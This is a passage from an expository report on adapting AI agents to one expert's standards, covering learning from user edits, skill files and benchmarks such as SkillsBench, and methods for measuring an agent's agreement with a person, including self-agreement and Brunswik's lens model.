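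To adapt the model's weights, the researchers condensed all the rounds of revision into a single solution and paired it with the agent's first attempt for DPO. They wanted the agent to produce the final version without waiting for comments. During training, they also generated new attempts and used each one as a worse alternative to the same final version. Training changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. In preliminary tests, two other training methods did worse. One rewarded the agent for high rubric scores, but the agent rarely produced a high-scoring solution to learn from.

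The rubrics began as criteria written by a model. After each round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised them to reflect what the person had changed or asked for, and the person could edit them or overrule a mark. Sonnet also did the automatic marking. For the main results, the researchers took the agent's first attempt at each task, before anyone had commented on it, and marked it against the final rubric for that task. They marked an unadapted agent's attempt in the same way:

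| What adapted | Task | Unadapted agent | Adapted agent | Final version, with the person's help | Relative gain from adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Abstracts | 81.7% | 85.4% | 89.5% | 4.5% |
| Context | Charts | 77.0% | 86.9% | 95.0% | 12.9% |
| Weights | Abstracts | 82.8% | 86.5% | 91.1% | 4.5% |
| Weights | Charts | 69.0% | 81.1% | 93.8% | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues give the last gain as 20.9 per cent in both their abstract and main text, but their table shows a rise from 69.0 to 81.1, which is 12.1 percentage points, or 17.5 per cent. The other three percentages match the table.

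In all four cases, the adapted agent's first attempt closed about half the gap between the unadapted agent's work and the final version. The averages include the first task, before the agent had learned anything, so the gain by the end of the 20 tasks may have been larger. The table can't show whether context or weight adaptation is better, because different people worked with each kind of agent and produced different rubrics.

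All four improvements were statistically significant, but the tests compared 100 pairs of results that came from only five people. The scores measure how often Sonnet judged that a draft met a person's criteria, not whether the person would have accepted it. For context adaptation, Sonnet also wrote the notes that the agent followed.

### Edits, messages and token costs

Using the sessions with agents that didn't adapt, Wang and colleagues tested how much an agent could learn from people's messages alone. They built one set of memory and skill files from everything people did, and another from only their messages:

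| What the files used | Abstracts | Charts |
|---|---|---|
| No files | 80.8% | 66.4% |
| Messages only | 81.9% | 68.0% |
| All actions | 84.9% | 75.6% |

Messages produced about a quarter of the improvement for abstracts and a sixth for charts. A system that accepted only messages might do better than this, because people who can fix a chart themselves have less reason to describe what is wrong with it. But the results suggest that an agent shouldn't ignore silent edits. If the editor corrects a title without comment, the agent should still compare the two versions.

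Weight adaptation made the agent cheaper to run. It read 63 per cent fewer input tokens than the context-adapted agent for abstracts and 88 per cent fewer for charts, because it didn't have to load notes. It also wrote slightly less than an unadapted agent, while the context-adapted agent wrote 20 per cent more for abstracts and 6 per cent more for charts. These figures don't include the cost of training. But the editor can't delete a mistaken rule about cities from the weights, as she could from a memory file.

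### Which corrections the agents learned from

Wang and colleagues looked at which criteria the agents met on their own only after adaptation, and which they still needed a person's help to meet. For abstracts, the adapted agents learned 70 to 74 per cent of what people had taught them about terminology and surface form, such as word limits and punctuation, but only 42 to 43 per cent of what they had been taught about specific detail and how to introduce the research problem.

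The charts showed a similar pattern. The agents learned 94 per cent of the requirements for a working web page and 75 per cent of those for matching the data, but they missed between 50 and 60 per cent of what people wanted in the use of colour, including what to highlight and how. The agents learned much the same kinds of knowledge whether their context or their weights were adapted, even though one supposed advantage of changing the weights is that the model can learn things nobody has put into words.

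As with DITTO, an agent that learned from the editor in this way would probably pick up her style before her judgement. Some of the difference may also come from the marking, since a model can check a word limit much more easily than it can judge whether an abstract frames its problem well.

### Faults the editor lets pass

On a busy day, the editor may fix a draft's title and leave two unsupported claims in the text. If the agent copies her final version, it will learn those claims along with the new title. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with PRELUDE, examined this problem.

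Each round of edits provably closes part of the gap between the agent's drafts and the editor's ideal version, under certain assumptions about how people edit. Suppose the editor has at least a 30 per cent chance of turning any draft into exactly what she wants. Her edited versions are then, on average, at most 70 per cent as far from her ideal as the drafts were. An agent that copies those versions perfectly gets no closer to her ideal than they are, however many it sees. If she then edits the agent's new drafts and it learns from those edits too, the remaining gap is at most 49 per cent of the original after two rounds and 34 per cent after three.

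A preference pair makes a weaker claim, that her version is better than the draft, and this is still true if she missed something. Misra and colleagues compared the two approaches using simulated users who either fixed every fault or fixed only some. After training, they had a user who fixed everything edit the agents' new drafts. The table gives the average number of edits relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better:

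| Training | Summaries, all faults fixed | Summaries, some fixed | Emails, all faults fixed | Emails, some fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying the edited version | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

When users fixed only some of the faults, copying was less effective, and on summaries it barely helped. DPO did better than copying with incomplete edits, but on summaries with complete edits it did worse than no training. Combining the two worked best for summaries but not for emails. The agents trained on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, far more than one editor could produce, so an agent trained on her edits might not show the same pattern.

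People also tend to accept a draft that is good enough. Gröner and Chiou cite an earlier objection to PRELUDE, that people who start from a finished summary will make the smallest acceptable change instead of writing what they would have liked best. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) uses people's own writing instead. If the editor occasionally wrote a title without seeing the agent's suggestion, her title would help show how far the agent's drafts are pulling her away from her own taste.

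If the expert changes nothing in a draft, it would be safer to record the draft as "no objection" than as approved, and to give it less weight than a correction, especially if she had it open for only ten seconds.

### Edits with reasons outside the task

Some edits have little to do with the quality of the work. The editor might cut a paragraph because the page is full, remove a name because a lawyer has called, or soften a sentence as a favour to the director. An agent that isn't given these reasons could learn to write shorter reports, leave out names and hedge its findings. Misra and colleagues' proof also assumes that a user's edits tend to move a draft towards what she wants, and edits like these may not.

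One remedy is to learn from only some of the edits. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an agent that helps with plans and emails. When a user edits an email, the agent learns from changes to format and style but ignores changes to content, such as a specific date. This makes sense for dates, which rarely apply to the next email. But the same filter would keep the editor's change from "Best regards" to "Thanks" and discard her change from "nationwide" to "in six cities", even though many of the most important corrections in her work are to content.

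TellOnce instead tries to decide whether each correction should last and where it applies, and it doesn't activate a rule when that is unclear. The agent could also ask the editor whether she cut a paragraph because it was weak or because there was no room for it. She can answer in a word or two while she still remembers the reason, and if there was no room, the agent doesn't need to change anything in its next draft.

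## Can one person's method be written into files for an agent?

After some interviews and a few months of corrections, the institute would have plenty of material on how its editor works, but it would be scattered through transcripts, logs and edited drafts. One way to make this material usable is to turn it into skill files, which an agent reads when they are relevant to its task. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the usual format for these files. According to *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), the format is now an open specification that a range of agent tools support.

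In this format a skill is a folder. As *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) explains, the only compulsory part is a text file called SKILL.md, which has a name and a short description at the top and instructions underneath. The folder can also contain reference documents, templates and small programs. An agent uses it in stages:

1. At the start of a session, the model sees only the name and description of each installed skill.
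2. When a task arrives, the model compares it with the descriptions and decides whether any of them fits.
3. If one does, the agent opens the full instructions.
4. It opens the reference documents or runs the programs only if it needs them.

An agent can therefore have fifty skills installed without reading fifty sets of instructions before every task. But in step 2 the agent guesses which file to open, and nothing in the system confirms that it opened the right one. If a skill's description mentions only flood reports, the agent may well ignore the skill when a report on rents arrives.

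| | What it holds | When the model uses it | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions for the work at hand | As soon as someone enters it | Write a different one |
| Memory store | Facts and records of past work | When a search finds them relevant | Add or delete entries |
| Skill file | A procedure, criteria and examples for one kind of task | When the agent decides that the task fits the description | Edit the text |
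| Trained model | Parameters adjusted to fit examples | Always | Train it again |

Skills and prompts overlap, since anyone can paste a skill file into a prompt. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) defines a skill by its content, which includes when to act, how to do the task, what tends to go wrong and how to tell when the work is finished. A tool, such as a search engine, only adds an action the agent can take. A skill doesn't have to involve tools and can be as simple as a review checklist.

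### A skill file for the editor

A short file for the editor's rule about titles might look like this:

> **Name:** title-scope
>
> **Description (trigger):** Use before giving a verdict on any report, and again if the title changes.
>
> **Procedure:** Open the methods appendix before the summary. List the places, dates and groups the data cover. Then read the title.
>
> **Criterion:** The title claims nothing about places, dates or groups outside the data.
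>
> **Exception:** A title may refer to a whole country if the researchers chose their sample to represent it.
>
> **Counterexample:** Do not return a report just because its data come from one county. The title passes if it names the county. (Source: her answer about an invented case. There is no real case yet.)
>
> **Ask her:** If the appendix calls the sample representative but doesn't explain how the researchers chose it, show her the passage before giving a verdict.

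Without the exception, the agent would return almost every national opinion poll, because pollsters question only a small part of the population. The counterexample covers a case that her past decisions don't, and the note about its source is a reminder that she may decide differently when a real case arrives.

The criterion still doesn't capture all of her standard. Suppose a report covers five northern cities and one in the midlands, and its title refers to "northern cities". An agent applying the criterion would object to the title, but she might accept it.

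### COLLEAGUE.SKILL

Few professionals will have time to write dozens of these files. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that uses a language model to write the files from a person's records. The system was originally meant to keep some of a teammate's review standards and working knowledge after they left, but it also has settings for public figures and personal relationships.

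The user provides a short profile and whatever records are available, such as work documents, emails, screenshots, or chat logs from services like Slack and WeChat. The system sorts this material into two tracks. The capability track covers procedures, technical standards, review criteria and lessons from past work, while the behaviour track covers tone and ways of dealing with people. Each track has its own editable document, and the system builds one skill from each document and a third that combines them. The institute could therefore install the capability skill alone, which would include the editor's title rule but not her two-line notes.

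People can correct the result in ordinary language, for example by saying "she would push back here". If the correction is about manner, the system records the scene, the wrong response and the correct one. For the editor, the scene might be a first-time author's report, with a two-line note as the wrong response and a full explanation as the correct one. If the correction is about the work itself, the system writes new text for the capability document. In both cases it archives the old version before rebuilding the skills, so the user can go back if the change makes things worse.

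The two kinds of correction leave different records, which is awkward for a system meant to preserve judgement. After a change of manner, the file keeps the example that prompted it. After a change to a work standard, the system keeps the new rule but doesn't make the same three-part record. The new text also replaces any section with the same heading, so if the section on titles has six rules and the new version contains only the corrected one, the other five are lost until somebody notices and restores them.

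Zhou and colleagues don't claim that their skills reproduce a person faithfully, and they report no test of whether an agent works better with one. They suggest some of the tests needed, such as whether a skill based on a colleague finds the same problems in a review as the colleague would. In late May 2026 the project had about 18,500 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and its gallery listed 215 skills, but they don't treat these figures as evidence that the skills work. They also warn that corrections can introduce the bias of whoever makes them. The risk is greater when the colleague has left, because the corrections then come from other people's memories of her.

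### KUPAS MASTER

A commercial platform from Shanghai Kupas Technology uses a more elaborate format. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a technical report by the company and Tongji University, describes how the platform first turns records and interviews into cases with six elements. For the editor's report on hospital waiting times, they might be:

- **Context:** the day before publication, after two reviewers had approved the report.
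- **Cues:** 41 hospitals in the appendix, but only 38 in a chart.
- **Judgement:** the missing three were large enough to change the headline figure.
- **Action:** she rang the author and stopped publication.
- **Boundaries:** she may delay a report but may not alter an author's data.
- **Outcome:** publication stopped, with the correct figure still unknown.

The platform then examines the material along nine dimensions: knowledge, attention, judgement, decision, association, anticipation, monitoring, habits and constraints. In practice these are questions, such as what she noticed first (attention), which earlier cases came to mind (association) and when she thought she needed to check again (monitoring). Anything reusable goes into one of six libraries, for rules, constraints, best practices, negative examples, corner cases and skills. The skills combine material from the other libraries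 into procedures.

The report also gives a precise way to check whether a rule has changed when someone summarised it. Let D(r) be all the situations in which rule *r* applies. If *s* is the rule as the expert gave it and *e* is the version in the file, then

B⁺ = D(e) \ D(s)  and  B⁻ = D(s) \ D(e)

B⁺ is the set of situations that the new version wrongly adds, and B⁻ is the set that it loses. Both should be empty. Suppose the editor says that she returns single-county surveys unless the title names the county, but the file contains only "return single-county surveys". B⁺ then includes every single-county survey whose title names the county, and a tester can invent one to see whether the agent wrongly returns it. If the agent can't tell whether a rule's conditions hold, the platform marks the rule's applicability as unknown, and the agent should look for the missing information before using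 the rule.

Kupas tested the platform with material from 20 randomly selected users in fields such as accounting, healthcare and mediation. Three agents answered the same 177 questions:

| Agent | Mean score out of 100 | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70.63 | 16.2 seconds |
| Base model with retrieval from the raw records | 79.75 | 34.0 seconds |
| KUPAS MASTER, with its assets and skills | 89.58 | 57.1 seconds |

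The KUPAS MASTER agent beat the agent with raw records on 176 of the 177 questions, but the vendor ran the comparison and a language model did the scoring. One of the seven criteria was appropriate use of tools and skills, which favours an agent that has skills to use. Without that criterion, the gap between the two agents only falls from 9.83 points to about 9.3.

The language model may also have preferred answers that looked thorough. The KUPAS MASTER agent organised its answers into procedures and often produced a finished document. Its gain over the agent with raw records barely correlated with the number of assets it had for a practitioner (a correlation of 0.07). Kupas takes this as a sign that small, focused collections can work well, but it could also mean that much of the gain came from the form of the answers.

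The scores don't measure agreement with the practitioners. One of them, who treats hypertension, supplied two national guidelines and a list of data fields for follow-up visits. An agent could learn good general practice from these documents, but not how this practitioner differs from others. People had also finished verifying only nine of the 818 candidate assets in the platform's review jobs. Kupas plans to add human marking, with each agent's identity hidden where possible.

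### One analyst over twelve weeks

An agent's files can also develop during everyday work. *Nurture-First Agent Development* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a method in which the agent begins with very little knowledge of its user and logs their conversations. From time to time, software searches the logs for patterns, and the ones the user confirms as right become skill files. Zhang calls this crystallisation.

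The case study followed one analyst of American shares with more than five years' experience and about 400 old research notes. In the second week, the agent rated a semiconductor company a "strong buy" because its revenue and margins were growing. The analyst objected that revenue growth alone was misleading, because these companies spend heavily on equipment, which reduces their free cash flow for two or three years. The analyst wanted cash flow to count for much more. The agent logged the mistake, added it to a list of recurring errors and changed the skill file. For companies with heavy capital spending, the file now multiplied the weight on cash flow by 1.5 and the weight on revenue growth by 0.7.

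These multipliers don't appear in the correction that Zhang quotes. If the agent added them, the file became more exact than the analyst had been, and someone reading "1.5" a month later might assume that the analyst had worked it out.

The conversations also brought out knowledge that was new to the analyst. One of the three investment strategies that the old notes seemed to contain turned out to be two, and the analyst confirmed never having separated them. The analyst described some of the other insights the agent recorded as "things I knew but had never articulated".

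The analyst judged 38 per cent of the agent's analyses useful in the first three weeks and 52 per cent after the first round of crystallisation. The figure rose to 71 per cent in weeks nine to twelve and 74 per cent after the second round. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the files. The analyst may have learned to ask better questions or judged the work more generously over time. Zhang accepts that the study shows only that the method is feasible. The paper also includes a proof that crystallisation never makes an agent's knowledge less valuable, but the proof assumes that people approve only correct patterns.

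*Mise en Place for Agentic Coding* (Zigler, 2026) reports a quicker method. At a hackathon, Zigler, who works for the software company LinearB, spent about twenty minutes dictating thoughts on good teaching, for use by agents that were building a classroom research program. Zigler believes this greatly reduced later revision, but the study again has one practitioner and no control group.

### Do skill files improve an agent's work?

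*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skill files on 87 tasks whose results a program could check, without a language model as judge. The files had to contain expertise for a whole class of problems, not the solution to one, and the instructions didn't mention them, so the agent had to find them itself. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, files chosen or written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. On office tasks, which are the closest to the editor's work, the rate rose from 40.5 to 53.0 per cent. The project's first author works for BenchFlow, which makes the software that ran the tests. The company therefore has an interest in the benchmark's success, though it has a less obvious interest in whether skill files work.

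Skill files can also lower an agent's performance. *SoK* (2026) reports that agents did worse with skills on 16 of 84 tasks in an earlier version of the benchmark. The largest drop was 39.3 points, in a case where the model was already doing well and the skill gave it conflicting guidance.

When Li and colleagues had three agents write their own skill files before starting work, the agents' pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without any skill files. Curated files raised the same agents' rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some agents never opened the files they had written, some spent effort writing files when they needed it for the task, and some followed advice that was wrong but stated confidently. The average loss in the earlier version was only 1.3 points, but the difference doesn't show that models have become worse at writing skill files. The earlier test used a different set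 of models, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) describes how the tasks have also changed since then.

Models write much better skill files when they have good material to work from. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, gave a model records of five earlier attempts to turn into a skill. On the tasks they took from SkillsBench, the pass rates were:

| Agent | No skill | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
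|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 50.8% | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 74.3% | 41.0% |

Both agents showed the same pattern on two other sets of tasks. The test was probably generous, because the records seem to have come from earlier attempts at the same tasks. *Repo-To-Skill* (2026) used a different source. An agent wrote more than 5,000 skills from 1,000 widely used collections of machine-learning code. In the developers' own tests, a research agent scored 9.2 to 134.3 per cent higher with these skills, depending on the benchmark.

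So what a file is based on seems to matter more than whether a person or a model writes it. A model could reasonably draft the editor's files from her decisions and interviews with her, as long as she checks them. The model should have the versions she accepted as well as the drafts she rejected, since the rejected drafts alone may not show what good work looks like.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at how skills changed the agents' work. In 65.7 per cent of the cases they classified, the skill mainly gave the agent a more reliable procedure, such as a sequence of steps or a final check. It mainly supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5 per cent. An instruction to read the appendix first is the kind of content that tended to help. But these tests used tasks whose outcomes a program could verify, and none measured whether an agent would choose as one particular person would when several choices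 were acceptable.

The number of files matters too. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, the proportion of opened skills that were the intended ones fell from 29.6 to 3.3 per cent, although the agents completed about as many tasks. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load, with distracting ones added from a collection of 34,000. Finding the right file was usually not the problem in SkillsBench, where each task came with its own relevant skills. Li and colleagues also found that skills with at most three modules worked better than larger collections. An editor with a dozen short files would be closer to those favourable conditions than a company that installs every file its staff have written.

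### Files or trained weights?

The institute could instead train the model on the editor's decisions, but then she could no longer correct a mistake by deleting one line, as she can in a file. The institute can also use the files with another company's model, whereas it would have to repeat the training from the original examples.

The same file may work better in some agent software than in others. In SkillsBench, skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by 18.2 points in Anthropic's own agent software, but by only 11.1 in OpenHands, an alternative. An agent may also break a rule it has just read, as many did in the TellOnce tests.

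A more basic objection, in Polanyi's spirit, is that a file can hold only what somebody has managed to put into words. The editor may know at once whether "northern cities" is an acceptable description of a survey that includes one city in the midlands, yet have no rule that would settle the next case.

But a file can include examples as well as rules. If it lists ten borderline titles with the editor's verdicts, a language model may pick up a pattern that nobody has stated. This weakens the objection without removing it, because ten examples may fit several patterns and the agent can read only a limited number of examples. At 300 words each, her two hundred verdicts would come to 60,000 words, which is a lot to load for every title. The agent could look up only the most similar cases, but then its judgement would depend on which cases the search found.

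Training can use all two hundred verdicts without making the prompt longer. Bridgewater scored a few points higher with training than with the best written instructions, but it was teaching a group's standard rather than one person's. In Wang and colleagues' study, which is closer to the editor's case, agents that adapted their weights learned much the same things as agents that adapted their context. Twenty tasks per person may have been too few for training to show an advantage.

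Starting with files makes sense for one professional, because they can be useful with only a few examples and she can check them herself. The institute should also keep the cases behind each rule, including the titles before and after her edits. If the agent follows the file and still misjudges borderline reports in ways she can't turn into a rule, those cases will be the examples it needs for training.

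## How can we tell whether the agent meets the person's standards?

Suppose the institute has an agent that reads the editor's skill files, or one with weights trained on her corrections. Before relying on it, the institute has to decide what counts as a right answer. It could test whether the agent does what she would do, whether she would approve of what the agent does, or whether she would endorse it after thinking the case through.

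What an editor would do, what she would accept, and what she would endorse on reflection can differ for a single report. At six on a Friday evening, the editor approves a report on school meals, and an agent that predicts her well approves it too. On Monday a colleague shows her a note sending the same report back to its author, and she says she would have been happy to sign that instead. Then they go through the appendix, and she decides that the report should never have gone out. The agent correctly predicted her approval, but she no longer endorses that decision after reflection.

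| Target | Test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What she would do | Compare the agent's verdicts with past ones it hasn't seen | Her mistakes count as right answers |
| What she would approve | Blind review: she judges work without knowing who did it | She may accept work that she wouldn't have chosen |
| What she would endorse on reflection | Review after discussion: she decides again after hearing the case for each verdict | A good arguer may talk her into something |

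### Running the three tests

For the first test, the developers hold back some of her decisions from training, perhaps the latest fifty out of two hundred. They also have to keep decisions on closely related work, such as an earlier draft of the same report, out of the training data, or the agent can look up the answer. Fifty decisions give only a rough estimate. If the agent matches 45 of them, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 per cent.

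Blind review takes more of her time, because she has to read the report as well as the note about it. In Cho and colleagues' tutoring experiment, experienced tutors rated replies without knowing which condition had produced them. The editor could review ninety notes in the same way: thirty from the agent, thirty of her own from more than a year ago, and thirty from an agent that has learned nothing about her. Suppose she would sign 27 of her own, 26 of the agent's and 25 of the unadapted agent's. The agent has done well, but the third group shows that it would have done nearly as well without any of her files.

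No published test of a personal agent seems to include review after discussion. A reasonable test would show the editor two unlabelled verdicts on the same report, with the best argument for each at about the same length. She would discuss them with a colleague and decide. A few weeks later, she would judge some similar reports without any arguments, to see whether her new view had lasted. The agent shouldn't present its own case. Armstrong and Mindermann's examples showed that the order of questions can change people's stated values, so the agent's verdict should come second in half the cases.

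Discussing only the cases where the agent and the editor disagreed can overstate the agent's accuracy, because it misses the mistakes they both made. Suppose they agreed on 42 of 50 reports, and after discussing the other eight, she sides with the agent on five. If all the agreements were correct, the agent was right on 47 reports, or 94 per cent. But suppose she also reviews ten of the 42 agreements and decides that she and the agent were both wrong about one. If that rate holds for the rest, they were both wrong on about four of the 42, and the agent was right on about 43 of the 50 reports, or 86 per cent.

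### How often do experts agree with themselves?

A score of 84 per cent on held-out decisions means little until we know how often the editor would reach the same verdict twice. Ashton (2000) reviewed research on whether professionals repeat their judgements and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". Most of the studies were in medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources and business, and they varied greatly in design and quality. Average consistency varied by field and by whether a study measured consistency within one set of judgements or stability over time.

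Later studies give very different figures. In *Quality assessment of expert answers to lay questions about cystic fibrosis*, four raters graded a set of medical answers twice. Depending on the rater, between 48 and 76 per cent of answers got the same grade both times. The rater with 48 per cent had a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so that rater's two sets of grades matched barely more often than chance would predict. When the researchers averaged the four raters' grades, 84 per cent of answers got the same grade both times.

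Experts are much more consistent on some kinds of question than others. In *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*, raters used a structured form to assess people's risk of violent extremism, and one group of items had an average kappa (a measure of agreement) of 0.86. Many of those items were close to matters of fact, such as whether the person had a previous conviction. In *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, three experts estimated correlations, then answered the same questionnaire again four and a half months later. Their reliability was 0.22, where 1 is perfect, but with only three people the margin of error covers almost any value.

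Two medical studies are more relevant to copying one person's standards because they also compared the experts with each other. In *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, 61 raters in Germany assessed the value of hospital pharmacists' interventions twice, 14 days apart. Their test-retest reliability was above 0.60 on all three scales and reached 0.74 on the clinical one, but agreement between different raters was poor. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, experts estimated whether patients who died after doctors withdrew life support might have recovered. The median change across 34 repeated assessments was zero, yet one expert was more pessimistic than the group in 9 of 12 cases and another was more optimistic in 20 of 26. In both studies, people had fairly stable standards that differed from their colleagues', and an agent can learn such standards only from the person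 who holds them.

None of these figures measures how consistent the institute's own editor is, so the institute would have to test that itself. She could judge thirty old reports again, with the authors' names removed, once she has forgotten her original verdicts.

### Dividing by self-agreement

Once the institute has that number, it can use it to put the agent's score in context. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, did this on a large scale. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then received one person's transcript and answered survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, twice, two weeks apart. The researchers scored each simulation like this:

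normalised accuracy = (how often the simulation matches the person) / (how often the person matches their own earlier answers)

On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, the simulations matched 68.85 per cent of the participants' answers, and the participants matched 81.25 per cent of their own when asked again. The simulations got nearly a third of the answers wrong, but the ratio of the two figures, 0.85, is easy to misread as 85 per cent accuracy.

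The ratio also makes weak predictions look good. In a later revision of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5, predictions based on the interviews were 69.4 per cent accurate, and participants agreed with themselves 79.5 per cent of the time. Predicting the most common answer to each question for everybody would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time, a normalised accuracy of 0.75, without using any information about the individual. The interviews closed half the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. Adding people's answers to other survey questions raised accuracy by about three more points.

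The equivalent for the editor is an agent that gives every report her most common verdict. If she publishes 80 per cent of reports, that agent would score 80 per cent, so an agent that scores 84 per cent has learned very little.

### Why her own consistency is not the limit

Dividing by self-agreement suggests that nothing can predict the editor better than she predicts herself, but this is false. Suppose she approves 90 per cent of short updates from regular contributors, and which ones she returns depends only on her mood. If she judged one of these updates on two separate days, she would approve it both times with probability 0.9 × 0.9 and return it both times with probability 0.1 × 0.1. So she agrees with herself

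0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82,

or 82 per cent of the time. An agent that always approves agrees with her 90 per cent of the time, and its normalised accuracy is 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10. An agent that copied her exactly, moods included, would match her only 82 per cent of the time.

If *p* is the probability of her more likely verdict on a report, an agent that always gives that verdict matches her with probability *p*, while she matches herself with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The difference is (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*), which is positive unless she always gives the same verdict or gives each verdict half the time. The true limit on an agent's agreement with her is therefore *p* for a single report, and the average of *p* over all the reports for a whole test.

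An editor's overall rate of self-agreement isn't enough to work out how often an agent could match her verdicts. Suppose she agrees with herself 75 per cent of the time. If she always gives the same verdict on half the reports and decides the other half at random, no agent can match her more than 75 per cent of the time. If she is slightly and equally inconsistent on every report, the limit is about 85 per cent. To tell these cases apart, she would have to judge each report several times, which few editors would agree to do.

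Self-agreement is still worth measuring, because it helps separate noise from real faults that an agent has missed. The agent that always approves is right 90 per cent of the time. If the editor agrees with herself 82 per cent of the time on these updates, the agent's errors are probably noise. But if she returns the same 10 per cent every time, those updates have a fault that she reliably sees and the agent misses. The agent scores 90 per cent in both cases, so the institute should also count how many of the updates she returned were also returned by the agent.

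### Does the simulation resemble the person or people in general?

Researchers call a simulation of one particular person a digital twin. Earlier work by Peng and colleagues had found that twins often resembled a generic respondent more than the person they were meant to copy. Park and colleagues repeated this test in the revised study, using 200 of their participants. For each one, they compared the twin with the real person and with a simulation that had no information about anyone:

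| What the twin was given | Agreement with the generic simulation | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 75% | 61% |
| Interview and survey answers | 64% | 73% |

The participants repeated 80 per cent of their answers. So a twin built only from demographic details was mostly generic, while one built from rich material was closer to the person it was modelled on. The institute can run the same check by comparing the trained agent's verdicts with the editor's and with those of an unadapted agent. If the trained agent agrees more often with the unadapted agent, most of its behaviour still comes from general training.

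The twins were much worse at predicting what people did with real money. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Park and colleagues put the choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error. When participants played again, their own choices differed by 0.21. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and twins with both interviews and surveys did slightly worse, at 0.29. Richer material also made the twins' choices correlate less well with the participants'. The researchers suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act when something is at stake. Similarly, an editor's account of her standards might not show how she applies them an hour before a deadline.

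The lowest error in the games, 0.24, came from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on participants' answers. The model achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer, and it had learned almost nothing about how the players differed.

Twins also repeated their own answers much more consistently than people did. Consistency is easy for a program and doesn't make the twin a better copy, but in some kinds of work it can make the twin more accurate than the person it copies.

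### When a model of the expert beats the expert

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported that a simple formula could predict better than a clinician, even though it was fitted only to that clinician's judgements. The explanation comes from the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed and other researchers turned into an equation in 1964.

Suppose the editor reads each report and predicts how many errors readers will later find in it. She relies on cues such as the sample size, the number of unsupported claims and the author's record. One formula gives the best prediction of the actual errors from those cues, and another gives the best prediction of her ratings. Both formulas are linear, which means that they multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. As Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set it out, her accuracy is then

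*r*ₐ = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* √((1 − *R*ₑ²)(1 − *R*ₛ²))

where

- *r*ₐ is the correlation between her ratings and the actual number of errors;
- *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it is high if she weighs the cues correctly;
- *R*ₑ measures how predictable the errors are from the cues;
- *R*ₛ measures how closely her ratings follow her own formula;
- *C* is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained.

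Let *G* be 0.9, *R*ₑ 0.7, *R*ₛ 0.8 and *C* zero. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50. The formula fitted to her ratings applies her weights the same way every time, so if the institute replaced her with it, *R*ₛ would become 1 and accuracy would rise to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The formula would be more accurate because fatigue and distraction wouldn't affect it, though it contains no knowledge that she lacks.

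Now let *C* be 0.3. This happens if she notices something that isn't among the cues, such as an author's evasive tone on the phone, or combines the cues in a way that a linear formula can't represent. The last part of the equation becomes 0.3 × √(0.51 × 0.36), or about 0.13, and her accuracy rises to 0.63. The formula's accuracy is still 0.63, so the two are now equal. Some of what looked like inconsistency was insight, and an agent that removed all of the inconsistency would lose that insight.

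### How often does this happen?

Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers (the version published in 2008 counts 249 tasks). People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and their formulas' accuracy averaged 0.64. *C* averaged only 0.05 overall, but it averaged 0.13 when people had to find or work out the cues themselves, compared with 0.03 when experimenters supplied them. An editor looks for her own cues, so she is more like the first of these groups.

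Models of judges have a smaller advantage over experts than over novices. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked at 52 tasks that resembled real decisions and found that the models were more accurate than the judges by 0.07 overall, by 0.12 for novices and by 0.03 for experts. The margin of error for experts runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so the models may have no advantage over them. Kaufmann and Wittmann write that the models were more accurate on 42 tasks, but by the rounded figures in their table it was 35, with 6 ties and 11 tasks where the judges did better. In one of those 11, ten clinicians estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests and beat their own models by 0.17.

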